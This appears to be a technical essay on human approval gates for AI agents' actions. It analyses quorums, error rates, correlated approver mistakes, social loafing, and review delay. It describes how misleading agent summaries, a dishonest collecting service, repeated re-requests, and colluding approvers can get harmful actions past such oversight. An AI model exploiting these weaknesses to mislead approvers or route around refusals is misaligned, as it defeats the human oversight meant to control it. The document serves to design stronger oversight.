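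Earlier testing had not exposed the problem. By August, the company had used a machine-checked mathematical model to show, among other things, that the links in an ordered chain formed a single line without loops, but this is also true of a chain signed backwards. Schrock claims no formal proof for the repaired version. Three programs, in JavaScript, Python and Go, give the same results on its test cases, but the same team maintains all three, so the same misunderstanding could affect them all.

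The flaw did not affect quorums in which order doesn't matter. Even for ordered chains, the repair proves only that the reviewer's signature depends on the owner's, not when either person signed or whether the reviewer read the owner's decision.

### What several signatures cannot prove

If two dishonest engineers approve a harmful deletion together, EP-QUORUM will allow it. Schrock tells developers not to describe a quorum as a way to prevent collusion. The signatures show afterwards which approvers' keys were used, and that may deter some people.

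The check that approvers are different people also depends on the company's list of approvers. Software can compare accounts and keys, but it can't detect when one employee has registered under two names with two phones. Anyone who controls the list could add their own key under a colleague's name. Schrock therefore wants the organisation, not the operator of the collecting service, to control the list.

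A valid signature does not prove that the signer understood the action. A dishonest service could give Asha and Ben different reasons to sign the same command, telling Asha that nothing reads from the table and Ben that the invoicing team has agreed to the deletion. Schrock's companion draft requires any reason the agent states to be identical for all approvers. Software written before that rule will still accept signatures that break it.

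Schrock also warns that adding approvers can make matters worse, because responsibility is spread across the group and nobody feels that their own decision settles anything. The draft cites no experiments to support this. It restricts quorums to rare actions with serious consequences, and recommends tracking how long people take to sign and how often they refuse. A company may give less weight to an approval that came seconds after the approver opened the request. But the collecting service supplies these times, so a company that doesn't trust the service has little reason to trust the times.

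### Splitting a key among several people

Some organisations split a secret key into shares so that any two of three holders can reconstruct it. This is often called threshold custody. It resembles a 2-of-3 quorum, but the holders may not have approved any specific action.

If Asha and Ben combine their shares to rebuild the production database key, that proves only that two shares were combined. Ben might have given his share to Asha months ago. The key isn't tied to one command, so whoever holds it can delete `orders` as easily as `orders_old`. Schrock says developers must not present combining shares as EP-QUORUM approval unless each holder also signs the exact action.

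An administrator who can switch off the approval gate can get around a quorum, but can't use a key that has been split among several holders. For a few very dangerous operations, a company could use both a quorum and a split key, with each holder approving the exact command before releasing a share. It would then have to destroy the rebuilt key after use, because anyone who kept a copy could run the next operation alone.

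## How another approver changes the errors

A second approver can catch a bad action that the first let through, but can also refuse a good action that the first was right to approve. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how to weigh these effects for an organisation that accepts or rejects projects. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's proposed actions.

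In their model, every project is either good or bad. A reviewer approves a good one with probability p and a bad one with probability q. For an approval gate, 1 − p is the rate of wrong refusals, and q is the rate of wrong approvals. Reviewers have some skill, so p is higher than q. They all want the same outcome, they tell each other only "yes" or "no", and one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The last assumption is often false for approval gates, but it makes the calculation easier to follow.

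### Both approvers, or either of them

Suppose one approver passes a good action with probability p and a bad one with probability q. If two such approvers decide independently and both must approve, these probabilities fall to p² and q². The formula is the same for a quorum of two and a chain of two, because the order doesn't affect whether both approve.

If either approver can allow an action alone, and the second sees whatever the first refused, an action is blocked only when both refuse it. A good action then passes with probability p(2 − p) and a bad one with probability q(2 − q). Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, describes this as giving a project a second chance, whereas requiring both approvals adds a second hurdle.

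A single gate does neither, because whoever answers first decides. The probabilities are p and q however many approvers are listed. The gate becomes the "either of two" case only if a refused request can reach someone else, as can happen when the agent asks again.

For a quorum of k out of n, where everyone can answer and a refusal isn't final, the chance that an action passes is:

```text
sum, for j from k to n, of  C(n, j) × x^j × (1 − x)^(n − j)
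```

Here x is p for a good action and q for a bad one, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j people approve.

As an illustration, suppose that p is 0.95, q is 0.20, and the gate receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are bad:

| Rule | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
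| One approver | 0.95 | 0.20 | 495 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Both of two | 0.9025 | 0.04 | 965 | 4 | 19,425 |
| 2-of-3, no veto | 0.993 | 0.104 | 72 | 10 | 20,973 |
| Either of two | 0.9975 | 0.36 | 25 | 36 | 10,575 |

The review counts apply when each person reviews a request only if their answer could still affect the decision. In the 2-of-3 case, for example, the third person reviews it only when the first two disagree.

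The 2-of-3 quorum makes fewer errors of both kinds than one approver, because two colleagues can outvote one person's mistake in either direction. It loses this advantage if one refusal can end the request, as in Django Workflow Kit. The action then passes only if the first two answers are both approvals, which gives the same error rates as having two approvers and requiring both to approve.

Unlimited repeated requests do far more damage. If the agent can keep asking until all five database engineers have refused, a bad action passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If every refused request went to two colleagues who could overturn the refusal if both approved, 99.5% of good actions would pass and 23% of bad ones. Compared with a single gate, that would mean about 447 fewer wrong refusals and about three more wrong approvals. This seems worthwhile unless the bad actions are very harmful.

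### When the second approval is worth it

In the example, requiring a second approver stops 16 more bad actions and refuses about 470 more good ones. It also takes 9,425 more reviews, because the second person has to check the 9,405 good actions and 20 bad ones that the first approved.

Let H be the harm from a bad action that runs, C the cost of a wrong refusal, and R the cost of one review. The second approval is worth requiring if:

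```text
16 × H  >  470 × C  +  9,425 × R
     H  >   29 × C  +    589 × R
```

If a review costs £2 and a wrong refusal costs £20, adding the second approver breaks even when a bad action does about £1,770 of harm. Reviews account for two-thirds of that amount, because it takes 589 of them to stop one bad action. If both people review every request at the same time, the company does 10,000 extra reviews, or 625 for each bad action stopped.

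Sah and Stiglitz explain the figure of 29 by looking at cases where two reviewers disagree. Among the 10,000 requests, two approvers would disagree on 940 good actions and 32 bad ones, or 29 good ones for every bad one. Requiring both approvals means refusing all of these. Ignoring the cost of reviews, this makes sense only if a bad action does more than 29 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

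The same formula puts one approver's pass rate exactly halfway between the rates for "both of two" and "either of two", for good and bad actions alike. If reviews were free, one approver would therefore tie for best only at the break-even point, where all three options are equal. Above that point, the company should require both approvals, and below it, the company should send refused requests to a second approver who can approve them.

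A single gate is best when the harm per bad action falls in a middle range, about £520 to £1,770 with the prices above. This range exists only because reviews cost money. The formula leaves out delay, which raises the upper limit because a second required approval makes good actions wait longer.

The break-even threshold depends heavily on the share of held requests that are bad. If one in ten is bad instead of one in a hundred, the threshold falls from 29C + 589R to about 2.7C + 55R. A second approver is therefore much easier to justify at a gate that holds only risky actions than at one that holds everything.

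### How many approvals to require from a larger group

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees in which every member reviews every project. For a committee of fixed size, requiring more approvals reduces wrong approvals and increases wrong refusals. The best number of required approvals depends on how often members make each kind of mistake and on the ratio of the harm from accepting all the bad projects to the benefit from accepting all the good ones.

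If this ratio is one and members make both kinds of mistake equally often, a simple majority is best. If the ratio is above one and members are more likely to pass a bad project than to refuse a good one, the committee should require more than a simple majority. If both conditions are reversed, fewer approvals are better. If only one is reversed, the best number of approvals depends on the exact ratio and error rates.

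Sah gives an exact formula for the best number of approvals to require. With three approvers and the error rates in the example, requiring one approval is best if a bad action does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Requiring two is best if it does between 1.8 and 140 times as much harm, and requiring all three is best above that. The cost of reviews doesn't affect these thresholds, because all three people review every request whichever rule applies.

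A larger committee should require more approvals, though Sah and Stiglitz find that the number should rise more slowly than the membership. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, it should rise by one for every two people added. When reviews are more expensive, the committee should be smaller and require fewer approvals, but its size should fall by more than the number of approvals.

Adding names to a quorum without raising the required number of approvals can make it a weaker control than a single gate. Suppose that two of the five database engineers must approve, that all five will answer if necessary, and that nobody has a veto. A bad action then passes with probability 0.26, compared with 0.20 for one approver, because any two lenient engineers are enough to approve it. Requiring three of the five would cut this to 0.06 and still pass 99.9% of good actions, but every request would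 need at least three reviews.

More complicated arrangements can do better. Sah and Stiglitz consider accepting a project if any one of several separate groups approves it unanimously. With two pairs of approvers, a good action passes with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.08, both better than with one approver. Adding enough layers would in theory remove all errors, but it would take too many reviews to be practical.

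In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz ask why organisations use simple rules when complicated ones can always do at least as well. They suggest that simple rules may hold up better when the mix of projects changes. Similar caution seems wise with approval gates, since few companies will know p, q or the share of bad requests well enough to tune an elaborate rule.

### How often people approve bad actions

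Two recent experiments suggest that 0.20 is optimistic for q. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. They approved 55% of unsafe actions and 92% of harmless ones with a conventional approval prompt, compared with 24% and 86% with the best of four displays.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Participants who had to approve actions one at a time let through about 40% of those that went beyond the user's request.

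Neither study tested professional approvers working on their own company's systems. Half the requests in the first study were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in the second. Real approvers see far fewer bad requests and may be less alert to them, but they know more about the system and have more to lose.

A second independent approver reduces the share of bad actions approved from q to q², a drop of q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. In the first study, that would stop about 25 more of every 100 bad actions with the conventional prompt and 18 more with the best display. If 1% of requests were bad, the second approver would break even when a bad action did about 31 times as much harm as a wrong refusal with the conventional prompt, or 66 times as much with the best display, before counting the extra reviews. The 29 in the example therefore does not apply to gates in general.

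Improving what one person sees may work better than adding another person. Two independent approvers with the conventional prompt would together pass 30% of unsafe actions and 84% of harmless ones. One person with the best display did better on both, and the median decision took 33 seconds, about as long as two 16-second decisions with the conventional prompt. The difference for harmless actions could be chance, since each display had only 20 participants. But the comparison favors the pair, because it assumes that two people reading the same prompt make unrelated mistakes.

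The simple formulas also assume that p and q stay the same when a second person joins. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the working paper behind a 1986 article, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) model reviewers who choose how strict to be. In one simple case, reviewers whose approval is enough on its own should be stricter than reviewers in a chain. An approver who knows that another check follows can therefore reasonably let more through, so both p and q may rise. People may also check less carefully when someone else is checking.

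### When approvers make the same mistake

Two approvers who read the same misleading summary may both approve for the same reason. The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation ρ, which is 0 if their decisions on bad actions are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The chance that both pass a bad action is then:

```text
q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)
```

With q at 0.20 and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 0.12. The second approver stops eight of the 100 bad actions instead of 16. In general, the number it stops is proportional to 1 − ρ.

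The effect on the break-even threshold depends on whether approvers also agree more about good actions. If ρ is 0.5 for both good and bad actions, extra wrong refusals halve as well, and the threshold becomes 29C + 1,178R. The company pays for about as many reviews but gets half the benefit. If approvers agree more only about bad actions, the threshold is 59C + 1,178R. A misleading summary could easily cause this second case, because it makes bad actions look good but doesn't change how people see good ones.

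Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, add correlations of this kind to Sah and Stiglitz's model, with separate values for good and bad cases. They show that as the correlation approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size acts like one member, however many approvals it requires. They also find that if members' errors overlap more on bad cases than on good ones, a very large majority can be weaker evidence than a smaller one, because near-unanimous approval may mean that the same thing fooled everyone.

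One study measured how much errors overlapped in 174,384 votes by 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation on bad cases was about 0.60 on a scale that assumes a hidden score behind each vote. If each model passes 20% of bad cases, that equals an ordinary correlation of about 0.37, so two such models would both pass about 10% of bad cases, compared with 4% if they were independent. When the same model voted repeatedly, its answers were so similar that a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. A company that wants an AI model as an extra approver should therefore not use a second copy of the first. The study measured only models, and people's errors may overlap more or less.

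Researchers who study voting often model a common cause as an "opinion leader" who influences everyone at once. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how to translate that influence into a correlation. For approval gates, the common cause is often the text on the approval page. Suppose the agent's summary is so misleading for 11 of the 100 bad actions that everyone approves them. For the other 89, each approver independently makes a mistake one time in ten. These numbers give almost exactly a q of 0.20 and a ρ of 0.5:

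| | Bad actions that pass, with the misleading summaries | Bad actions that pass, with the summaries fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20 | 10 |
| Two approvers | 12 | 1 |
| Three approvers | 11 | 0.1 |

Adding a second approver without fixing the summaries cuts wrong approvals from 20 to 12, and even a hundred approvers would let 11 through. Fixing the summaries and keeping one approver cuts wrong approvals to 10, with no extra reviews. Adding a second approver after that stops nearly all of those 10.

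An accurate prompt can also mislead every approver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of the 290 reports it examined to approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run. A second approver who sees the same prompt gets no more information about the script than the first did.

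Giving the approvers separate evidence lowers ρ. For `orders_old`, one engineer could read the agent's explanation while the other sees only the command and a list of jobs that recently read from the table. The explanation can then mislead the first engineer but not the second. This works only if the list comes from the database's own records. If the agent writes both documents, its misunderstanding can affect both.

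Hossain and colleagues built their best display on this principle. A trusted program records what the agent did and where each file came from, without using the agent's account. But this program can itself be a common cause of errors. In a separate test, it detected 89% of violations, and a violation it misses doesn't appear on any approver's screen. It would be safer for at least one approver to check another source, such as the invoicing system.

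Approvers who talk to each other can also share mistakes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation and shared sources of information among the reasons votes are correlated, and notes that adding voters achieves little when the correlation is high. Discussion can still help if one engineer tells the other about the invoicing job, but it hurts if she tells him only that the request looks fine.

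The correlation can also be negative. If a data owner and a security reviewer each pass 20% of bad actions, but each misses only faults that the other knows how to spot, no bad action gets both approvals and ρ is −0.25. Real specialists won't divide the faults so neatly, but even a partial division lowers ρ.

With three or more approvers, the error rate depends on more than the correlation between pairs. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) attributes this point to Kaniovski, who showed in 2010 that groups with the same individual skill and the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. With q at 0.20 and ρ at 0.5, a 2-of-3 quorum would approve a bad action about 13.6% of the time in the case of the misleading summaries above, but 15.2% of the time if all three approvers instead copied one person's decision half the time and judged independently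 otherwise. Companies should therefore find out why their approvers make the same mistakes, as well as how often.

### Honest mistakes and dishonest approvers

Everything so far assumes that approvers are trying to make the right decision. Sah and Stiglitz leave incentives aside to show that honest errors alone can make organisations perform differently. But a second approver is much more useful against a dishonest colleague than against honest errors.

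Suppose one of the database engineers wants to do damage and has 100 chances to approve a harmful action. Under a single gate, all 100 can go ahead if this engineer answers first, which is easy for someone expecting the request. If an honest colleague with a q of 0.20 must also approve, only 20 go ahead. The second approver stops 80 harmful actions, compared with 16 when both people are honest.

Even a colleague who approves 55% of unsafe actions, like the volunteers with the conventional prompt, would stop 45 of the 100. The colleague may not need to understand the command. If a thief is using a stolen login, asking the login's owner in person whether she made the request could be enough. A colleague who approves everything without looking stops nothing, but the dishonest engineer can't be sure in advance that the colleague will do that.

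Adding approvers to a single gate increases this risk, because each of them can approve an action alone. If each of five engineers independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one is dishonest, but only a 0.1% chance that at least two are. The 0.1% figure would be higher in practice if a dishonest engineer could recruit a colleague or learn a colleague's password.

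A dishonest approver may also look for the most lenient colleague. In a 2-of-5 quorum without a veto, they can send the request to each of the four honest engineers until one approves it. With a q of 0.20, the chance of getting that approval is 59%. If the gate picks the second approver and treats that person's refusal as final, the chance is 20%. For this threat, how the gate chooses the second approver matters almost as much as requiring one.

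The protection disappears if the two approvers are colluding, because their decisions are then perfectly correlated. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) analyses this with a formal model of AI agents. In the model, a participant is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, that participant could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever the others did. A process protects against one rogue participant if every harmful outcome has at least two responsible participants. Protecting against k colluding participants requires at least k + 1 responsible participants for each harmful outcome.

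If two approvers must both agree, either can block a harmful action, so the arrangement meets this standard for one dishonest approver. Meeting it for two colluding approvers takes a third whose approval is also required. A 2-of-3 quorum without a veto doesn't meet the standard even for one dishonest approver, because an honest approver can't block an action that the other two approve. It may still stop most harmful actions in practice, but both honest approvers must refuse each one.

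## Whether people check less carefully when someone else checks too

The simple formulas for two approvers assume that someone who stops 80 of every 100 bad actions alone will still stop 80 when a colleague also has to approve. That may not hold, because people tend to put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. The effect tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when everyone does the same work, and when the others seem good at it. All three conditions could apply to two engineers reading the same request to delete `orders_old`.

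Working with others can also make people try harder, either because someone else is present or to make up for a weak partner. The most useful experiments therefore measure how closely people look as well as what they find, since a pair may miss something through bad luck rather than lack of effort.

### Two people who can't see each other's results

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) used a task modelled on breast cancer screening, where two radiologists may read the same X-rays. Participants had to find the letter E in noisy images and ignore the letter F. Each image stayed blurred except in a small rectangle around the mouse pointer, so the software could record how much of the image a person uncovered and for how long. The 320 images contained 36 targets, nine in each of four blocks. After about nine seconds on an image, a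 coloured frame signalled that people should move on, but they could keep searching.

The first experiment used blinded checks, in which the second person doesn't see the first person's result. Cymek analysed the results of 60 people, of whom 20 worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Those 40 were told that only the pair's joint result would count, which should encourage loafing.

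Inspectors showed no sign of checking less carefully when someone else checked too. First and second inspectors searched for about as long as people working alone and uncovered about as much of each image. Together, a pair found an average of 6.38 of the nine targets per block, compared with 3.58 for one person. Pairs also raised more false alarms over the whole session (3.00, compared with 1.60).

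A mark from either inspector counted for the pair. If a mark is treated as a refusal, this is the same as a two-person approval in which either person can veto. A target that both people miss is then a wrong approval, and a false alarm is a wrong refusal. Adding the second person cut the share of bad actions approved from 60% to 29%. Over the session, a pair found about 11 more targets than one person, but also raised 1.4 more false alarms and spent 39 more minutes searching.

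These pairs would have done worse than one person working alone if a target had counted only when both members marked it. Judging from the averages, both members found the same target only about 2.2 times per block. A gate applies this rule if it sends every refused request to a second person who can approve it, because a bad request is then stopped only if both people refuse it.

Two independent inspectors, each as good as the people who worked alone, would find 63.7% of the targets. (The paper gives 64.93%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The pairs found 70.9%, but first inspectors found 4.47 targets per block and second inspectors 4.10, compared with 3.58 for people working alone, though these differences could be chance. Two inspectors with those scores and independent errors would find about 6.5 targets per block, slightly more than the pairs did, so the 70.9% doesn't show that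 working in pairs made errors unusually independent.

This puts the correlation between their misses at roughly 0.07, far below the 0.5 in the earlier example of misleading summaries. That makes sense, because nothing in the images was likely to mislead both people in the same way, whereas an agent's explanation could mislead both approvers who read it.

### When the second person sees the first one's marks

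In Cymek's second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. A script actually made the marks, and it marked every target correctly in the first three blocks and none in the last. This imitated a reliable colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
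| Share of image uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors, a statistically significant difference. But they spent only 8% less than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the 21% gap arose because first inspectors, who expected a partner to see their marks, searched for longer than people working alone. That difference was just short of statistical significance. The experiment therefore didn't find social loafing in the strict sense of making less effort than when alone.

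Pairs still beat individuals in the last block, finding 67% of the targets. Two independent people would have found 59%, based on solo scores in that block, or 63%, based on solo scores over the whole session. The pairs were partly artificial, because Cymek combined the results of a first inspector with those of a second who had responded to the script and never seen the first inspector's marks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how each position affects a person than of how well a real pair would do.

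Second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms than people working alone. Cymek suggests they needed stronger evidence before marking anything themselves. If approvers behave the same way, a second approver might seldom refuse what the first has approved. Fewer harmless requests would be refused, but an objection to deleting `orders_old` would also be less likely. Second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, though with only 19 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop.

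The effect was larger in an earlier experiment that Cymek reviews, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a highly reliable partner's verdicts did much less checking than people working alone. When the verdicts were hidden, second checkers didn't reduce their effort. Pairs found more defects than individuals in both cases.

How carefully people check also seems to depend on how reliable the first checker is. In a document-checking study that Cymek describes, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In a study of materials testing, second inspectors who were told that their partner was highly experienced did no worse than the others, but they could see that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws.

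People may therefore check less carefully once they learn that the first checker leaves little for them to find. If so, putting the best engineer first in a chain could make the next approver less careful and more likely to miss that engineer's rare mistakes.

### Two people watching the same machine

Studies in which two people monitor automation at the same time are less encouraging. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. They flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and six times it recommended a response that the gauges or map contradicted. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

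On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. A second crew member made no significant difference to either figure. If two people had each missed unannounced events at the average rate, independently of each other, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. The published account, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), also concludes that teams and individuals were equally prone to both mistakes.

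The experiment didn't measure how closely each person watched the gauges, so the result doesn't prove that anyone was loafing. Both crew members also received the same faulty advice, which could have misled them both. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up. A companion study used professional pilots, but Skitka notes that it had no comparable group of pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

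Training people about these particular mistakes reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59. Neither telling people they must verify every recommendation nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen had a significant effect. A banner that asks approvers to check carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). In their simulation of a chemical plant's control room, an automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. Participants had to open two raw readings to verify it. This task is closer to an approval gate than a letter search, because an approver may also need to compare a machine's account with independent records. The 36 participants had two other tasks at the same time, and those in pairs knew that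 only their joint checking result would count.

A person working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 proposals, compared with 85 for a person in a pair. Together, a pair checked 125, but the difference from 112 wasn't statistically significant. The researchers conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person.

That conclusion is too strong for a study of this size. If both members of a pair had checked as much as people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 proposals. Loafing therefore removed about half of the expected gain of 25 proposals, and the study was too small to tell whether the other half was real. The trend over time is more worrying, because approvers may do the job for years. People working alone checked slightly more as the 48-minute session went on, while people in pairs checked slightly less, and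 the pairs' lead nearly vanished after the first eight minutes.

The automation in that study never failed, so the study couldn't show whether less checking meant more missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested this and a possible remedy. People in pairs who expected only a joint evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair did no better than one person. When people in pairs expected individual feedback after the experiment, they checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

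### How much loafing it takes to cancel the benefit

A drop of 25% could wipe out the benefit of a second approver. In the earlier example, one approver lets through 20 of every 100 bad actions. If two approvers each stop 25% fewer than they would alone, each stops 60 and lets through 40:

| | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, full effort | 20 | 20 |
| Two approvers, full effort | 4 | 12 |
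| Two approvers, each stopping 25% fewer | 16 | 28 |

If the approvers' mistakes are independent, the second approver still helps a little. But if a misleading summary or some other common cause raises the correlation between their mistakes to 0.5, two approvers who loaf let through more bad actions than one who doesn't. At that correlation, two approvers stop being better than one once each lets through about 31 of every 100 bad actions instead of 20. The 25% comes from a laboratory task with different error rates, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that loafing and shared mistakes are much worse together than separately.

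Adding more people could make things worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who studies nuclear security, in which each extra person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. For example, suppose one person catches 90% of faults and everyone's rate falls by 15 percentage points with each person added. Two people then catch 94% between them, four catch 91%, and five catch 83%. The size of the drop is assumed, but the example gives some support to Schrock's warning that adding approvers can spread responsibility too thinly.

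The first checker may also be a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) compared people who inspected circuit boards alone with people who did so alongside a robot. People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, according to *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (Talking Logistics, 2023). Both groups said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. A company that adds an AI reviewer before its human approver should therefore measure whether the human misses more errors, because asking the approver may not reveal it.

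### Evidence from hospitals and breast screening

Hospitals often have two people check a patient's medicine. For example, one nurse works out the dose and another repeats the calculation. Cymek summarises interview studies in which this practice risked making each person feel less responsible and put in less effort. Other problems raised in the interviews were staff skipping the second check under time pressure and deferring to authority. These are believable warnings from people who know the work, but interviews can't show how often a second check fails or how many errors it prevents.

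Some of the studies that Cymek reviews found that two radiologists reading each mammogram detected slightly more cancers than one, while another found no difference. In one of these studies, a rise in false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. A Dutch study found that second readers who could not see the first reader's result detected marginally more cancers than those who could, with slightly more false alarms.

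None of these screening studies measured effort directly, so a small benefit from a second reader could mean that radiologists check less carefully when a colleague reads the same X-ray, or that both miss the same hard-to-see cancers. A hospital might get radiologists to look harder by giving them feedback, but that won't help them find tumours that don't show on the X-ray.

### From images and gauges to an agent's command

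Every target in Cymek's letter search was on the screen, and several participants found each one. But the command to delete `orders_old` doesn't mention invoicing, so a second engineer's check would add little unless one of the engineers looked beyond the command.

Checking a medicine is a closer match in one respect, because a nurse can recalculate the dose from the prescription and the patient's weight without relying on a colleague's answer. For `orders_old`, the equivalent would be to query the database for the jobs that have read from the table. But for many agent actions, no calculation can show whether they are right. Two people could look up the invoicing job and still disagree about whether to keep old records for an auditor.

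Approvers also usually answer requests in the middle of other work, like participants in the plant studies, where loafing was clearest. But the simulated plant moved on if nobody began checking within five seconds, while a gate that fails closed keeps the action waiting. So participants could loaf by doing nothing, but an approver who loafs has to click "approve" without looking. That click might make people feel more responsible, or it might become a habit.

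Most participants in these experiments were students working for about an hour, sometimes with a stranger, whereas approvers know their colleagues' reputations. The letter search, like the studies of approval prompts, had far more bad cases than a real gate would, with a target in one image in ten. People are more likely to miss rare things. Cymek suspects that people may loaf more in real workplaces, where they may feel less observed than in a laboratory.

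Experiments on teams working with AI don't necessarily fill this gap. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams* (2025) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results without AI, with its help, or by guiding an AI that did the work. It compared teams only with other teams, so it can't show what a second overseer adds. A direct test would give the same agent requests to single approvers and to pairs, hide the first decision from the second approver in half the pairs, and record which evidence each person opened.

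### Getting two real checks

The easiest precaution is to hide the first decision until the second approver has recorded their own. If the page displays "1 of 2 approvals: Asha", Ben knows that a colleague he trusts found nothing wrong. The laboratory evidence for hiding it is moderate, since Cymek's pairs did about equally well in both experiments. But in the chemical-quality study, effort fell only when the second person could see the first person's verdicts.

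In an ordered chain, the security reviewer can tell that the data owner approved even if the page hides the decision, because a refusal would have ended the request. To keep the check blind, the gate has to send the request to both people at the same time. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, this raises the number of extra reviews by about 6% compared with asking them in turn.

For high-value chains, Schrock instead advises showing later approvers the earlier decisions. Some evidence supports this too. *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration* describes studies by Mayer and Heck in which each person saw the previous person's judgement and could change it. The final judgements were about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent ones, and sometimes more accurate. But those participants could improve an answer, whereas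 an approver usually has to say yes or no. The studies also compared chains with an average, not with a rule that lets one objection stop the action.

A reasonable compromise is to show later reviewers the earlier reviewers' findings but not their verdicts. The data owner's note about when invoicing stopped using the table helps the security reviewer decide what to ask, but knowing that he clicked "approve" doesn't. The gate should also link to the job log behind his note, so that she can check whether he read it correctly.

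Recording each person's decision separately makes individual feedback possible. The 2018 experiment suggests that expecting such feedback can prevent loafing, but a log that nobody reads is unlikely to have the same effect. However, most requests are harmless, so the record of someone who approves everything will look almost perfect.

Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. A gate could occasionally send approvers a fake request, such as one to delete a table that invoicing obviously uses, and tell them afterwards whether they caught it. If both approvers sometimes received the same test, the company could also estimate how often they make the same mistake. These tests take approvers' time, and the gate must prevent test requests from running even if everyone approves them.

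Giving approvers different work is another option, since people tend to loaf less when their contribution is unique. One engineer could find out which jobs read from `orders_old` while the other checks that the backup can be restored, and each would have to enter their findings before approving. But as in a chain of specialists, only one person then checks each fact. Both engineers should separately look up the fact most likely to cause an outage if they get it wrong, here whether anything still reads from the table, before either sees the other's answer.

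## What each arrangement costs in delay and reviewers' time

Sending a request to both approvers at once keeps their checks separate and shortens the wait. How long the requester waits depends on how many people are allowed to answer and how many answers are required.

### How long a request waits

A simple model for roughly estimating delay assumes that a gate notifies n approvers at the same moment and that each takes T minutes on average to approve, independently of the others. It also assumes that response times follow an exponential distribution, so the expected remaining wait for a person who hasn't yet responded is still T, however long they have already taken. If T is 60 minutes, half of people respond within 42 minutes and one in 20 takes more than three hours.

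The fastest of n people answers after T/n minutes on average. That leaves n − 1 people, and the fastest of them takes another T/(n − 1). The average wait for k approvals is therefore:

```text
T × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))
```

With five engineers and T at 60 minutes, the first approval takes 12 minutes, the second 15 more and the third another 20, so two approvals take 27 minutes and three take 47. An ordered chain of three named people takes 180 minutes because each starts only when the previous one has finished. Asking all three at once would take 110 minutes.

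Short time windows, such as EP-QUORUM's default of 15 minutes, look risky on these numbers. If Asha signs first and each of her two colleagues takes an hour on average, the chance that either signs in time is 39%. If they each took ten minutes on average, it would be 95%.

The model leaves out refusals, nights and weekends. It also assumes that people answer just as promptly when others could answer instead, which the experiments on loafing give some reason to doubt. If sharing the request among five engineers doubled each one's response time, a single approval would take 24 minutes instead of 12, still much less than the hour's wait for one named person.

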